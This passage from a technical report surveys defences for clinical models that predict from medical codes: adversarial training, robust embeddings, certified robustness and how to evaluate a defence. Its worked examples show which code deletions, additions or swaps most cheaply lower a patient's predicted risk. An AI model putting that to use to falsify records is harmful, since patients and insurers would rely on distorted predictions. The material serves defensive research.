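If each search returns one altered record, 20 rounds of training cover at most 20 of the 3.3 trillion possible altered versions of a patient's record. The model may learn to withstand those versions but few others.

Part of the problem is that models can memorise the altered examples they are trained on. Image models can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on their training data but do much worse on new images, which *Soften to Defend* (2024) calls robust overfitting. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, found the same problem in text, which is discrete like medical codes: the loss on altered test texts rose as training continued. They concluded that the models were memorising the altered training texts, and they reduced the effect with flooding, which keeps the training loss from falling too low.

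A model can also overfit to the search method used to find attacks during training. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) warns that training against one attack can leave a model open to others. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) tested attacks that could change only a few pixels in small colour photographs. The model classified 0.0% of attacked images correctly after training with a one-step search, compared with 36.2% after training with a 20-step search. The one-step search had chosen poor positions for its changes. An attack on medical codes also has to choose a few positions among many, so a search with few steps could fail there for the same reason.

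Evidence of robust overfitting on categorical tables is less direct. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) trained models without attacks by penalising their sensitivity to each feature. Their method beat the best robust training methods by about 0.4% to 12.2% on average in accuracy under attack, especially on data with many features. Overfitting to a few attacks could explain this pattern, but so could a search that found only mild attacks. No one appears to have measured robust overfitting on medical codes.

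Training against a greedy search could also make that search less reliable. Suppose the search keeps deleting the heart failure code, and the model learns to rely on the furosemide code whenever heart failure is missing. The model then predicts a high risk if either code is present, a pattern that a greedy search misses. It would pass a greedy test, yet deleting both codes would still flip its prediction.

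### What faster computers would change

At a million scores per second, checking every pair of substitutions takes 0.36 seconds per patient, so the 200,000 searches would take about 20 hours. Checking every set of three would take 229 days on one computer, or a little over two days on 100, because different patients can be searched in parallel. Checking every set of five would take two years even on 10,000 computers. Exact adversarial training is therefore realistic for very small numbers of substitutions. For larger numbers, more computing power allows a wider search but doesn't guarantee finding the worst case.

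A search that scores real codes needs neither gradients nor rounding. It would also reduce overfitting to weak attacks, as a longer search did for images. Preventing a model from memorising a small cohort would still require more patients or some form of regularisation.

Deciding whether a patient's record should keep its label after an edit swaps a diabetes code requires clinical judgement about each permitted edit and an estimate of how often people falsify such codes. More computing can't supply either, and hospitals don't have the estimate.

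## Which training methods for discrete data could carry over to medical codes?

Several training methods make models of discrete data harder to fool, but no one appears to have published a test of any of them as a defence for a model that uses medical codes. The evidence comes mainly from news articles, film reviews, biomedical text and fraud detection. Two approaches look easiest to adapt. One searches over probabilities instead of codes, and the other trains the model on the results of a fast search over real codes. Methods that alter embeddings or penalise a model's sensitivity need no search, but they do not cover every edit.

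### Searching over probabilities

Xu and colleagues turn the choice of codes in the inner maximisation into a choice of probabilities. Each position in the record gets one probability for its original code and one for each permitted substitute. Probabilities can change gradually, so the search can follow a gradient. At the end, the algorithm draws altered records from the probabilities and trains the model on them. The search solves

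$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\bigl[L(\theta,x',y)\bigr]-\lambda\Bigl[\sum_i-\ln\pi_i(x_i)-\zeta\Bigr]^{+}$$

π is the full set of probabilities, and the first term is the average loss over records drawn from them. πᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability of keeping the original code at position i, so the sum grows as the search becomes more likely to change codes. Once the sum exceeds a limit ζ, a penalty weighted by λ applies.

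With the made-up weights from the previous section, the invented patient's last visit gives a score of 1.3, a predicted risk of death of 0.79 and a loss of 0.24. In this example, each of her three codes has one permitted substitute.

| Original code (weight) | Substitute (weight) | Loss after the swap | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure (1.1) | Heart muscle disease (0.5) | 0.40 | +0.16 |
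| Acute kidney failure (0.9) | Chronic kidney disease (0.6) | 0.31 | +0.07 |
| Type 2 diabetes (0.3) | Type 1 diabetes (0.4) | 0.22 | −0.02 |

The last column is also the gradient at the start of the search, which is how fast the average loss rises as probability moves from the original code to the substitute. The search therefore shifts probability mostly towards heart muscle disease, a little towards chronic kidney disease, and not at all towards type 1 diabetes.

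Suppose the algorithm stops at a 90% chance of changing the heart muscle disease code and a 10% chance of changing the chronic kidney disease code. Then 81% of the visits drawn change only the heart code, which lowers her risk to 0.67. Another 9% change both codes, 1% change only the kidney code, and 9% change nothing. These percentages assume that each draw picks one definite code. If only one change is allowed, the algorithm has to discard the visits with two.

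The limit ζ applies to the sum in the penalty, not to the number of changed codes. In this example, visits average exactly one change, but the sum is 2.4 (−ln 0.1 − ln 0.9). Developers would have to find a suitable ζ by trial. Xu and colleagues tried several limits in their attack tests, drew 100 records for each, and counted a success if any record within the budget fooled the model.

With many positions, the algorithm can't average the loss over every combination, so it estimates the gradient from random samples. An ordinary random draw jumps from one code to another and has no gradient. The Gumbel-softmax formula replaces it with a smooth approximation:

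$$x'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\bigl((\ln\pi_{ij}+g_{ij})/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_k\exp\bigl((\ln\pi_{ik}+g_{ik})/\tau\bigr)}$$

The g terms are random noise, and τ controls how close the result is to a definite choice. Without noise, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 stay the same when τ is 1 and become almost exactly 1 and 0 when τ is 0.1. The network therefore still receives fractions of codes during the search, and because ordinary training never included such fractions, its gradient for them can be misleading. Xu and colleagues use the same formula to draw the training records, so these can also contain fractions, though a small τ keeps them close to definite codes.

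The table compares this search with the greedy one when each may change five features.

| Data | Values per feature | Greedy search | Search over probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | 1,103 | 91.2% in 43 s | 96.6% in 15 s |
| News articles | 70 | 86.6% in 16 s | 90.2% in 17 s |
| Gene sequences | 5 | 83.7% in 0.9 s | 92.9% in 3.0 s |

The search over probabilities fooled the model more often on all three datasets, but it saved time only where each feature had many possible values, as in the intrusion records. An attacker limited to ten substitutes per code has few values to choose from, which is closer to the gene sequences. That attacker would use probabilities to make the attack stronger or to process a whole batch of patients at once.

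### What this training achieved on text

In each round of training, the algorithm optimises the probabilities for a batch, draws several altered records from each set, and updates the network on them. The algorithm starts from a network that is already robust, so developers need to apply another defence first. Xu and colleagues report running times for the attack but not for the training.

They tested the defence on news articles, where the attack swaps characters, and on film reviews, where it swaps words for synonyms. The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly before and after an attack that tries every combination of substitutes at the most influential positions. The review results are for an LSTM.

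| Training method | News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 → 16.9 | 84.5 → 5.1 |
| Probabilistic | 85.4 → 49.4 | 81.4 → 62.7 |
| Probabilistic, with TRADES | 86.1 → 48.7 | |
| HotFlip | 86.0 → 35.7 | 82.6 → 24.8 |
| Any small change to the embeddings | | 67.5 → 20.3 |
| Mixtures of synonyms' embeddings | | 82.2 → 65.3 |

Probabilistic training tripled accuracy on the news articles under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered ones by six percentage points. The model was still wrong on about half of the attacked articles. Neither using the TRADES loss nor adding unaltered reviews to the training batches changed the trade-off between accuracy on attacked and unaltered text much.

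The defended models also did slightly better against Xu and colleagues' attack than against the exhaustive one (66.1% versus 62.7% on the reviews). The undefended model showed a similar gap, so the difference is not clear evidence of overfitting to the attack used in training.

Xu and colleagues did not use the intrusion records, which resemble medical codes more than text does, in their defence tests. They explain that this dataset and the gene sequences contain no more than 1,000 samples each, although they list 242,467 intrusion records and 3,190 gene sequences for the attack tests. Their attack also treats features separately, and *Tabular Bench* criticises it and similar attacks for ignoring relationships between features. In a health record, drawing features separately could put type 1 and type 2 diabetes in the same visit.

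### Passing robustness to boosted trees

Boosted trees have no useful gradient for this kind of search, so Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues first train a neural network and then pass its embeddings to the trees (*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*).

They measure the attacker's budget in money. For each feature, a table gives the price of changing any value into any other, with an infinite price for impossible changes. The total price of an attacker's changes can't exceed the budget. In their fraud data, a new Yahoo address costs $0.12, an EarthLink address $50 (it requires an internet contract) and a stolen Visa card $20. Prices can depend on direction: switching from a paid email address to a free one costs $0.10, and switching the other way costs $10.

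The search resembles PGD. It takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point where each feature's fractions add up to 1 and the total price is within the budget. Unlike Xu and colleagues' method, it doesn't draw samples from these fractions, so the network trains on records whose email provider is, for example, 60% Gmail and 40% Yahoo. These mixtures include every real change within the budget. They also include records that nobody could submit, and guarding against those may reduce accuracy.

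Training alternates between updating the rest of the network on unaltered records and updating the embeddings on altered ones, so that robustness comes from the embeddings. A tree can still split between two embeddings that are almost identical, so the algorithm merges the closest ones and replaces each group with its average. Ordinary software then trains the trees on the merged embeddings.

The table shows the accuracy of LightGBM before and after an attack. Each dataset was balanced, so guessing would give 50%.

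| Data | Attacker's budget | Ordinary training | Robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | $10 | 81.2 → 53.9 | 79.3 → 78.5 |
| Credit applications | $1 | 74.1 → 49.2 | 68.1 → 67.5 |
| Simulated card purchases | $100 | 83.1 → 69.9 | 79.6 → 72.5 |

The gains on payments and credit applications were large, though the model for credit applications lost six points on unaltered records. On card purchases, LightGBM gained 2.6 points under attack and two other boosted models gained half a point or less. On the payments data, the method took 9.5 minutes to learn the embeddings and a few seconds to train boosted stumps (trees with a single split), while an earlier robust training method for stumps took almost four hours.

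In four of the 12 combinations of dataset and tree model, the attack didn't lower accuracy, probably because merging had hidden every change within the attacker's budget from the trees, just as grouping codes by CCS category hides MedAttacker's substitutions. For medical codes, robust embeddings would in effect be a learned grouping, based on which codes an attacker can easily swap and which can be grouped together without harming the prediction.

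The method would also have the same weakness as grouping. Each feature in the fraud data has exactly one value, so every change is a swap. A visit can contain any number of codes, so deleting its only heart diagnosis changes the input however the codes are merged. Treating each code as a yes-or-no feature doesn't solve this, because merging "yes" with "no" would remove the diagnosis from the model.

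The tests included no health records. Kireev and colleagues object to a breast cancer dataset that others had used, partly because patients would have no reason to distort their own diagnosis. That is a fair criticism of that dataset, but in the German transplant case, doctors falsified entries to help their patients.

### Altering embeddings directly

Adversarial training in embedding space changes the embeddings without mapping them back to real words or codes. The simplest version lets the search move each word's embedding a limited distance in any direction. This was the worst defence on film reviews in Xu and colleagues' comparison. It lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by 17 points, and the model still misclassified four out of five attacked reviews.

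A version called ASCC, which allows only mixtures of the embeddings of permitted synonyms, did best. Both versions work in embedding space, so the list of permitted substitutes probably accounts for much of the difference. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* gives one reason, which is that the embeddings of synonyms can be far apart. A small region around a word then misses some of its synonyms and may include unrelated words.

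ASCC could carry over to swaps between medical codes if developers had a good list of substitutes, but it would not protect against added or deleted codes. Suppose a network adds up the embeddings of all the codes in a visit, and each embedding has length 1. Deleting a code shifts the total by 1, so training on shifts of up to 0.1 would not cover it. Training on shifts of up to 1 would, but only by teaching the network to make the same prediction whether or not any one code is present. To cover deletions as well as swaps, developers could include a blank among the substitutes. Training would then include partial or complete removal of a code without including every other change of the same size.

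### Penalising sensitivity without an attack

Another option is to train the model to respond less to its inputs, without searching for harmful changes. Input-gradient regularisation adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, in the form given by *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024):

$$\min_{\theta}\ L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\bigr\rVert$$

The penalty is large when a small change to the record would change the loss a lot. Adversarial training has a similar smoothing effect, but indirectly. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that the penalty protected image classifiers at least as well as adversarial training, and that combining the two worked better still. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, a far smaller increase than with ten-step PGD.

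The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, which is a problem for codes. Suppose a network predicts a risk of 0.8 for a patient with a heart failure code and 0.3 without it, and its output is almost flat near both inputs and steep between them. The gradient at the real record is then close to zero, and so is the penalty, even though deleting the code lowers the predicted risk by 0.5.

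Zhou and colleagues use a measure that can capture such jumps. Their method, IGSG, combines integrated gradients, which measure how much each feature contributes, with smoothed gradients, which average the slope over slightly altered inputs. The standard definition of an integrated gradient is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-\bar x_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(\bar x+t(x-\bar x)\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

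Here f is the model's prediction and x̄ is a baseline record. The integral averages the slope along the path from the baseline to the patient's record. If the baseline is the same record without heart failure, the result for that code is exactly 0.5. But if the baseline is an empty record, every code the patient doesn't have gets a contribution of zero, so a penalty on integrated gradients alone would not protect against false additions.

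IGSG's advantage over robust training was larger on data with many features, which is encouraging for medical codes. But the abstract describes the data only as categorical datasets from various fields, so the result is weak evidence about diagnosis codes.

Constraining a model can also make it easier to attack. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* compares LSTMs that predict heart disease from the diagnosis codes of 7,314 patients. One was restricted to positive weights, which makes greedy search for an attack more reliable. A fast attack needed 1.4 changes on average to fool this model and 1.9 to fool the ordinary one, although the two were about equally accurate on unaltered records (93.0% and 93.2%).

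The difference seems to come from how easily the attack found harmful changes. When Wang, Han and colleagues gave a full greedy search up to an hour per record, it fooled both models every time, with an average of one change. A quick test would have made the ordinary model look slightly safer, although it was just as fragile. Requiring positive weights differs from Zhou and colleagues' penalty, which aims to reduce the effect of each change, but the result is still a reason to test any regularised model with both short and long searches.

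### Training on the output of an attack

The most direct approach is to attack the training records and add the altered records to the training data. HotFlip, for example, uses gradients to estimate which single replacement would raise the loss most. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, training on HotFlip's altered examples helped on both kinds of text, but much less than probabilistic training did.

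*Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) applied adversarial training to four language models on five tasks, including judging whether one clinical statement follows from another. The study altered texts with HotFlip and three other attacks. Misspellings lowered the models' scores by 21 points on average, and word substitutions by 19. Training on a mixture of original and altered texts raised scores on altered texts by 11.3 points and on the originals by 2.4.

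The gain on unaltered text, which contrasts with the losses in Xu and colleagues' experiments, may come from having more training data. When the mixture included both misspellings and substitutions, the gain was largest on the task with the fewest training examples (3.9 points with 675 examples) and smallest on the task with the most (2.3 points with 190,000).

The robustness figures may be too favourable. Moradi and Samwald generated the altered training texts in advance, so their method is data augmentation as this report defines it. They also appear to have tested the retrained models on texts altered to attack the original models, without running new attacks on the retrained ones. Some of the words they treat as synonyms differ in medical meaning. In one example, they replace "acute" with "severe" in the description of a heart attack, although "acute" refers to how suddenly an illness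 begins.

Clinical text can also affect coded records, because some hospitals use software to suggest codes from notes. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020) shows that misspellings can mislead such software. In one bypass patient's notes, the misspellings left only one of the model's top five codes correct. High blood pressure disappeared from the five, and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, appeared. A prediction model that used these codes would receive false codes from different clinical categories, and training on same-category swaps wouldn't cover such errors.

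Published studies of coded histories have covered attacks but not adversarial training. Ye and colleagues, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, and Wang, Han and colleagues all attacked models that use diagnosis codes, but none appears to have trained a model on the resulting adversarial examples. Orsini and colleagues explicitly exclude robust training from their study of categorical data. Yu and colleagues did train on adversarial samples from MIMIC-III, but their inputs were summaries of measurements rather than codes. Work on foundation models for health records, such as CoMET and ETHOS, does not appear to include adversarial training on codes either. Among language models that use patient records, the closest example is EHR-RobustGym, which trains agents on realistic errors instead of searching for the most harmful ones.

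Computing time is no longer a good explanation for this gap. Bao and colleagues' FEAT attack takes about a third of a second per patient. At that speed, attacking 7,314 records in each of 20 rounds would take about 14 hours on one computer. The search would probably slow down as the model became harder to fool, but the experiment looks feasible.

### What a version for health records would need

Nobody has built the method described here. It is an inference from the experiments above and from how health records differ from text and payment data.

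Training with substitutions could carry over to medical codes, but each code would first need a set of allowed substitutes. A medical ontology, which arranges concepts by meaning, can supply closely related codes. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) does this for terms in research abstracts using the UMLS, a large collection of linked medical vocabularies. Its mildest change replaces a term with a synonym. A stronger one replaces it with another concept of the same type, so that colorectal cancer can become advanced bladder cancer. That is harmless when the model only has to recognise a case-control study, but it would be a serious error in a model that predicts death. Clinicians would therefore have to check the ontology's substitutes and remove any that change the patient's risk of the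 predicted outcome.

Co-occurrence, which SurvAttack also uses, works for adding codes but less well for swapping them. A plausible extra diagnosis is one that similar patients often have, but two codes for nearly the same condition may rarely appear together because the person coding the visit chooses one of them. A better test for swaps would be whether both codes tend to appear alongside the same other diagnoses and drugs. Developers could also allow swaps between codes that clinics or coding software are known to confuse, even if the codes belong to different categories.

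Adding, deleting and swapping codes should carry separate penalties. Suppose deleting the invented patient's acute kidney failure carries a penalty of three points, because her creatinine results would contradict the record, and every other change carries one. An attacker limited to three points would delete heart failure, add metformin and delete diabetes, which lowers her predicted risk from 0.79 to 0.38. If every change carried one point, the attacker would delete kidney failure instead of diabetes and reach 0.25. Swaps need their own penalty because replacing heart failure with heart muscle disease, for example, leaves a heart diagnosis in the visit, so it may attract less notice than a separate deletion and addition.

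Codes within a visit have no order, but Xu and colleagues' method needs positions. One solution is to give each existing code a slot and add an empty slot to each visit, though the model would still have to ignore the order of the slots. In the standard case of 85 codes in 20 visits, each occupied slot would have 12 options: the original code, ten substitutes and a blank. If each empty slot could stay blank or take one of 50 plausible additions, the search would involve 2,040 probabilities per patient. By comparison, Wang, Han and colleagues represent each patient as 200 visits with 4,130 possible codes, or 826,000 yes-or-no entries.

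After each draw, the algorithm would have to round any fractions to real codes, reject contradictory visits, remove duplicates and recalculate any counts the model uses, as Melo and colleagues do for card payments. It should choose visits as well as codes. Ye and colleagues argue that attacks designed for text pick poor positions in health records because they overlook how codes are grouped into visits.

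If a model has no gradient, a bandit search could replace the search over probabilities. Orsini and colleagues describe one that treats each feature as a slot machine with an unknown payout. At step t, it picks the feature with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_j+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\ln t}{2T_j}}$$

Here μ̂ⱼ is the average success so far from changing feature j, Tⱼ is the number of times the search has tried it, and α controls how much the search explores. After 100 steps with α = 1, the second term is 1.07 for a feature tried twice and 0.21 for one tried 50 times, so the search keeps returning to features it has rarely tried. The search needs only the model's predictions, so it would also work for boosted trees. But it has to try every feature once before it can compare them. With thousands of possible codes, a short substitution set would save more time than a better search method.

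## Can robustness to a fixed number of code changes be proved?

Developers can prove, at least for small numbers of code changes, that no permitted set of changes would alter a particular patient's prediction. For one or two changes, they can check every possibility. For about five, the general methods make the model predict from a small part of the record, so patients whose risk shows in only a few codes get no guarantee. No one appears to have published such a proof for a model that uses medical codes.

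### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof about a single prediction. If f is the model and S(x) is the set of records an attacker can reach from record x, it states that

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in S(x)$$

Surviving an attack is much weaker evidence than a certificate, because it shows only that one search found no harmful change. According to *CERT-ED* (2024), later attacks routinely break published defences. A certificate doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only the changes in S(x), so a proof for five substitutions doesn't cover a sixth substitution or an added code.

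A certificate does not show that the prediction is correct. A model that predicted "no disease" for everyone would be certified for every patient, for any number of code changes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of records whose prediction is both correct and provably stable. This can still mislead when the disease is uncommon, because the constant model would be right about most patients, so a hospital would need separate figures for patients with and without the disease.

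### Hiding most of the record

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced a method that works with any kind of classifier. The method randomly keeps k of the d positions in an input, hides the rest and classifies what remains. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

Suppose an attacker changes r positions. A partial record that includes none of them is identical to the one the model would have seen without the attack, so its vote stays the same. The attack can therefore shift the share of votes by no more than the chance that a partial record includes a changed position:

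$$\Delta=1-\binom{d-r}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

If a share p of the partial records supports a two-class prediction, the prediction is safe when p − Δ > 0.5. In the standard case of 85 codes and five substitutions, keeping ten codes gives

$$\Delta=1-\frac{75\times74\times73\times72\times71}{85\times84\times83\times82\times81}\approx0.47$$

More than 97% of the partial records must then agree. The required agreement depends on how many codes the model sees:

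| Codes kept (of 85) | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 61% | 67% | 77% |
| 10 | 62% | 72% | 82% | 97% |
| 20 | 74% | 92% | Impossible | Impossible |

Keeping fewer codes lowers the threshold a prediction must meet to be proved robust, but it also gives the model less information about each patient. If 11 or more codes are kept, no prediction can be proved robust to five code changes.

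If a borderline patient's partial records split 80 to 20, the prediction would be provably robust to two code changes, but not three, when each partial record contains ten codes. Some patients would also get the wrong prediction without any attack. By the same formula, a diagnosis recorded at five of the 85 positions appears in only 47% of the partial records, and one recorded once appears in 12%. If the model predicts a high risk only when that diagnosis is present, most partial records will give a low-risk prediction, and so will the majority vote. The method suits patients whose illness shows throughout their history, but it could miss those with a single important code.

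A hospital could protect alarms by requiring less than a majority of the votes to raise one. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a filter that flags unsafe content. An attacker might shift up to 47% of the votes with five substitutions, so if 20% were enough for an alarm, an alarm with more than 67% would withstand any five substitutions. But there would be more false alarms, and no patient without an alarm could have a certificate, because a 47% shift would be enough to raise an alarm even for a patient who started with no votes for one.

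There are about 3.1 trillion ways to keep ten of 85 codes, so p has to be estimated from a sample. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 partial images for each estimate, and their certificates hold with 95% confidence. A small sample can make certification impossible. Even if 100 sampled partial records all agreed, the 95% lower limit for p would be 97.0%, below the 97.4% needed in the example.

Their results on images show the trade-off that comes with the guarantee. The last column gives the number of changed pixels that at least half of the test images provably withstood.

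| Images | Accuracy of an ordinary model | Accuracy with ablation | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 |

The digit model was probably more robust than its certificates show. An attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, so the true limit is between 8 and 31.

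The model has to train on partial inputs and needs a symbol for "hidden" that differs from every real value, so in a health record a hidden code must not look like an absent one. Random hiding doesn't prevent memorisation. On CIFAR-10, the model that saw 75 pixels at a time classified 99% of partial training images correctly but only 74% of partial test images, although it had probably never seen the same partial image twice. A model trained on a small group of patients could memorise them in the same way.

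### Added and deleted codes

Ablation over 85 positions covers replaced codes, but an attacker may also add codes. One older approach treats the record as a long list of yes-or-no entries and flips each at random with the same probability. This fails on health records because nearly every entry is "no". The heart-failure data in the MedAttacker experiment contain 8,692 different codes, with about four recorded per visit. Flipping 1% of the entries would add about 87 false codes to each visit.

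*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) solves this by adding entries with a much smaller probability than it deletes them. In the simplest version, the noise only deletes entries.

Suppose the noise deletes each code with a probability of 80%, and an attacker deletes five codes. In 33% (0.8⁵) of the random versions of the original record, those five codes are missing anyway. After the attack, the model would receive only these versions. If the model gave a different prediction for 16% of all versions, in the worst case all of them would fall within this 33% and make up almost half of it. The attack therefore cannot change the majority prediction if the model gives that prediction for more than 84% of all versions.

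Added codes are harder to deal with. The noise removes three added codes together in 51% of versions (0.8³), so at least 98% of the original versions must agree to secure a majority. For four added codes the figure is 41%, and no level of agreement is enough. For r changes and a deletion probability q, the conditions are

$$p>1-\tfrac12q^{r}\ \text{(deletions)},\qquad p>\frac{1}{2q^{r}}\ \text{(additions)},\qquad p>\tfrac32-q^{r}\ \text{(swaps)}$$

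With q = 0.8, the model sees 17 of the 85 codes on average, and the required agreement is:

| | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions | 60% | 68% | 74% | 84% |
| Additions | 63% | 78% | 98% | Impossible |
| Swaps | 70% | 86% | 99% | Impossible |

For deletions, this clearly improves on ablation, which requires 97% agreement for five changes and shows the model only ten codes. The methods are almost the same for swaps when they hide the same share of codes.

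Bojchevski and colleagues tested their method on a citation network, in which a model classifies papers by their words and links. When the attacker could change words, ablation and equal flipping both certified about two changes per paper on average. Noise that deleted 60% of the words present and added 1% of those absent certified ten deletions or 3.4 additions. Noise that deleted 80% and added none certified 18.7 deletions or 2.1 additions. Accuracy on unaltered papers differed by at most 2% between noise levels. The method may certify fewer changes to medical codes, because losing one diagnosis can matter more than losing one word.

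The weak protection against additions is less of a problem because the hospital computes the certificate on the record it has, which someone may already have altered. Removing the false entries recovers the genuine data, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out for networks. If an upcoded record has a certificate for five deletions and contains at most five false codes, the true record would have received the same prediction.

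### Certificates for replaced words

Wang's thesis, which introduced the MATCH detector, also presents WordDP, a certificate for texts. WordDP adapts differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a published statistic. It treats the text as the database and each word as a person's data. It draws random versions of the text with up to L words replaced by synonyms and averages the model's predictions, giving more weight to versions whose predictions stay close to the original.

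In theory, replacing up to L words can then change the average score of any class by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more randomness. An attack could divide the leading class's score by e^ε and multiply a rival's by the same factor. The prediction for class c is therefore safe if

$$\mathbb{E}[f_c(x)]>e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne c}\mathbb{E}[f_i(x)]$$

With two classes, the higher score must exceed 73% for ε = 0.5 and 95% for ε = 1.5. At ε of about 1.5, almost none of the film reviews in Wang's tests met the threshold.

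WordDP took 6.3 seconds per film review and 3.2 per news article. In the same comparison, the earlier method in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which also samples synonyms, took 230 seconds per review and 97 per article.

Wang also attacked the texts that had certificates. The model classified at best 97.2% of the altered reviews correctly, but only 71.9% of the altered news articles. Wang reports almost perfect accuracy on the unaltered articles under this defence, so valid certificates should have kept accuracy on the altered ones much higher. The attack also replaced names, so it may have used substitutes outside the defence's synonym list. If it did not, the guarantee must be weaker than it is in theory. Wang does not explain the result, so WordDP needs checking before anyone adapts it to medical codes.

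Replacing codes also differs from replacing words. Two synonyms should lead to the same prediction, so guaranteeing this does no harm. But a certificate that covers swapping type 2 diabetes with type 1 guarantees the same prediction for both diseases, even where the difference affects the risk.

WordDP doesn't cover added or deleted words. CERT-ED and RS-Del certify robustness within a limited edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. RS-Del (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) works by deleting parts of a sequence at random. Both methods may suit token-based models such as ETHOS, because patients' histories vary in length.

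### Exact answers for small budgets and simple models

For one or two code changes, checking every possible altered record is better than random smoothing. It works with any model, needs no retraining and leaves accuracy unchanged. It also identifies the changes that would flip a prediction, so an auditor knows which entries to verify.

In the standard case, checking all pairs of substitutions takes 0.36 seconds at a million scores per second. If any of the 8,692 codes can be added to any of the 20 visits, checking all pairs takes more than four hours per patient. If clinicians limited additions to 50 plausible codes per visit, the check, including deletions, would take about two seconds.

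Logistic regression allows an exact answer for any number of equally weighted changes, because ranking the codes finds the worst case. At the invented patient's last visit, the worst single change lowers her predicted risk to 55%, and the worst two lower it to 33%. At a threshold of 50%, her high-risk prediction is therefore certified as robust to one change but not to two.

*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extends this to boosted stumps. Each stump splits on only one feature, so the effects of different features add up, and the worst r categorical changes are again those with the largest effects. For numerical features, the method calculates the exact distribution of the model's output under random noise instead of sampling it. It then shifts that distribution by the worst categorical effect, which gives one certificate for both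 kinds of data. Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds in total, whereas ordinary smoothing typically needs 100,000 samples for each input.

Most boosted trees have several splits, so the effect of one code depends on others. Adding up each tree's worst case still gives a valid limit, but it may be far too pessimistic, because the worst cases for different trees may require contradictory changes.

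*Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) avoids this problem by dividing the features into groups, training a separate model on each group and taking a vote. Changing one feature can affect only one vote, so no four changes can overturn a 15 to 6 result. With 21 LightGBM models, at least half of the test records provably withstood three changes, compared with at most one change under random ablation. But accuracy fell to 66%, from 88% with a single model. For health records, developers could group codes by clinical category, so that each swap within a category would affect only one vote.

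### Certificates on clinical data

Many hospital models combine codes with laboratory values, and separate certificates for the two are not enough. Suppose 90% of the random versions of a record support a prediction, and the worst changes to either the codes or the laboratory values could reduce that to 60%. The prediction would keep its majority under either attack alone, but might lose it under both together. Delattre and colleagues prove that such certificates can't in general be combined, and derive a joint one. They tested it on filters for harmful combinations of text and images, and on a table with categorical and numerical features.

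Clinical tests of any certificate are rare. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology*, a review, found that few cardiovascular studies offer robustness guarantees. *Vancomycert* (2026) proves that a neural network for dosing the antibiotic vancomycin never pushes the drug above its safe limit. The network was trained on synthetic data, and the proof does not cover the effect of falsified entries.

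The closest test on patient records is in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026), which uses clinical notes. A language model received certificates for five of 20 examples. A smaller model, BERT, received none and could not have received any, because the test used 100 altered versions of each example and needed at least 528 to establish 99% stability with high confidence. BERT had also abstained on 28 of the 30 examples before any alteration. The certificates appear to be based on a sample of altered notes, so they show that most changes are harmless but don't rule out a harmful one.

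The share of patients who would qualify and the loss of accuracy are therefore unknown for models that use medical codes. Measuring them would take little computing once someone had trained a model on partial records. Classifying 10,000 partial records for each of the 1,848 heart-failure test patients in the MedAttacker experiment would require about 18.5 million predictions, which would take about 18 seconds at a million per second.

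## How should a defence be tested?

Without a certificate, developers have to test a defence by attacking it, and a weak attack can make an ineffective defence look effective. Researchers have repeatedly published defences for image models that failed as soon as someone designed an attack for them. Most tests on clinical data still use attacks that don't take the defence into account.

### Why published figures fail to hold

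Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven, including thermometer encoding, relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training and held up, but neither was very strong. One classified 47% of small colour photographs correctly under attack. The other classified only 15% correctly, even though the attacker's changes to the images were limited to about half the size.

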